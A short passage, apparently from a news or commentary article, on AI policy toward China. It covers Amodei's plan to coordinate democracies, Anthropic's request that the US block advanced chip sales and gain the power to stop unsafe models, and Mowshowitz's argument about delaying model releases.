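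Amodei's answer is to hold China back by other means. The September plan put coordination among democracies before any agreement with authoritarian governments, though Amodei said the order wasn't strict. Anthropic's policy chief, Sarah Heck, asked the US government to block sales of the most advanced chips to China and to give itself the power to stop unsafe models at home. Mowshowitz agrees that the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. Delaying releases by a few weeks would use up less of that lead than slowing research, as Amodei is asking, because the unreleased models would still exist.
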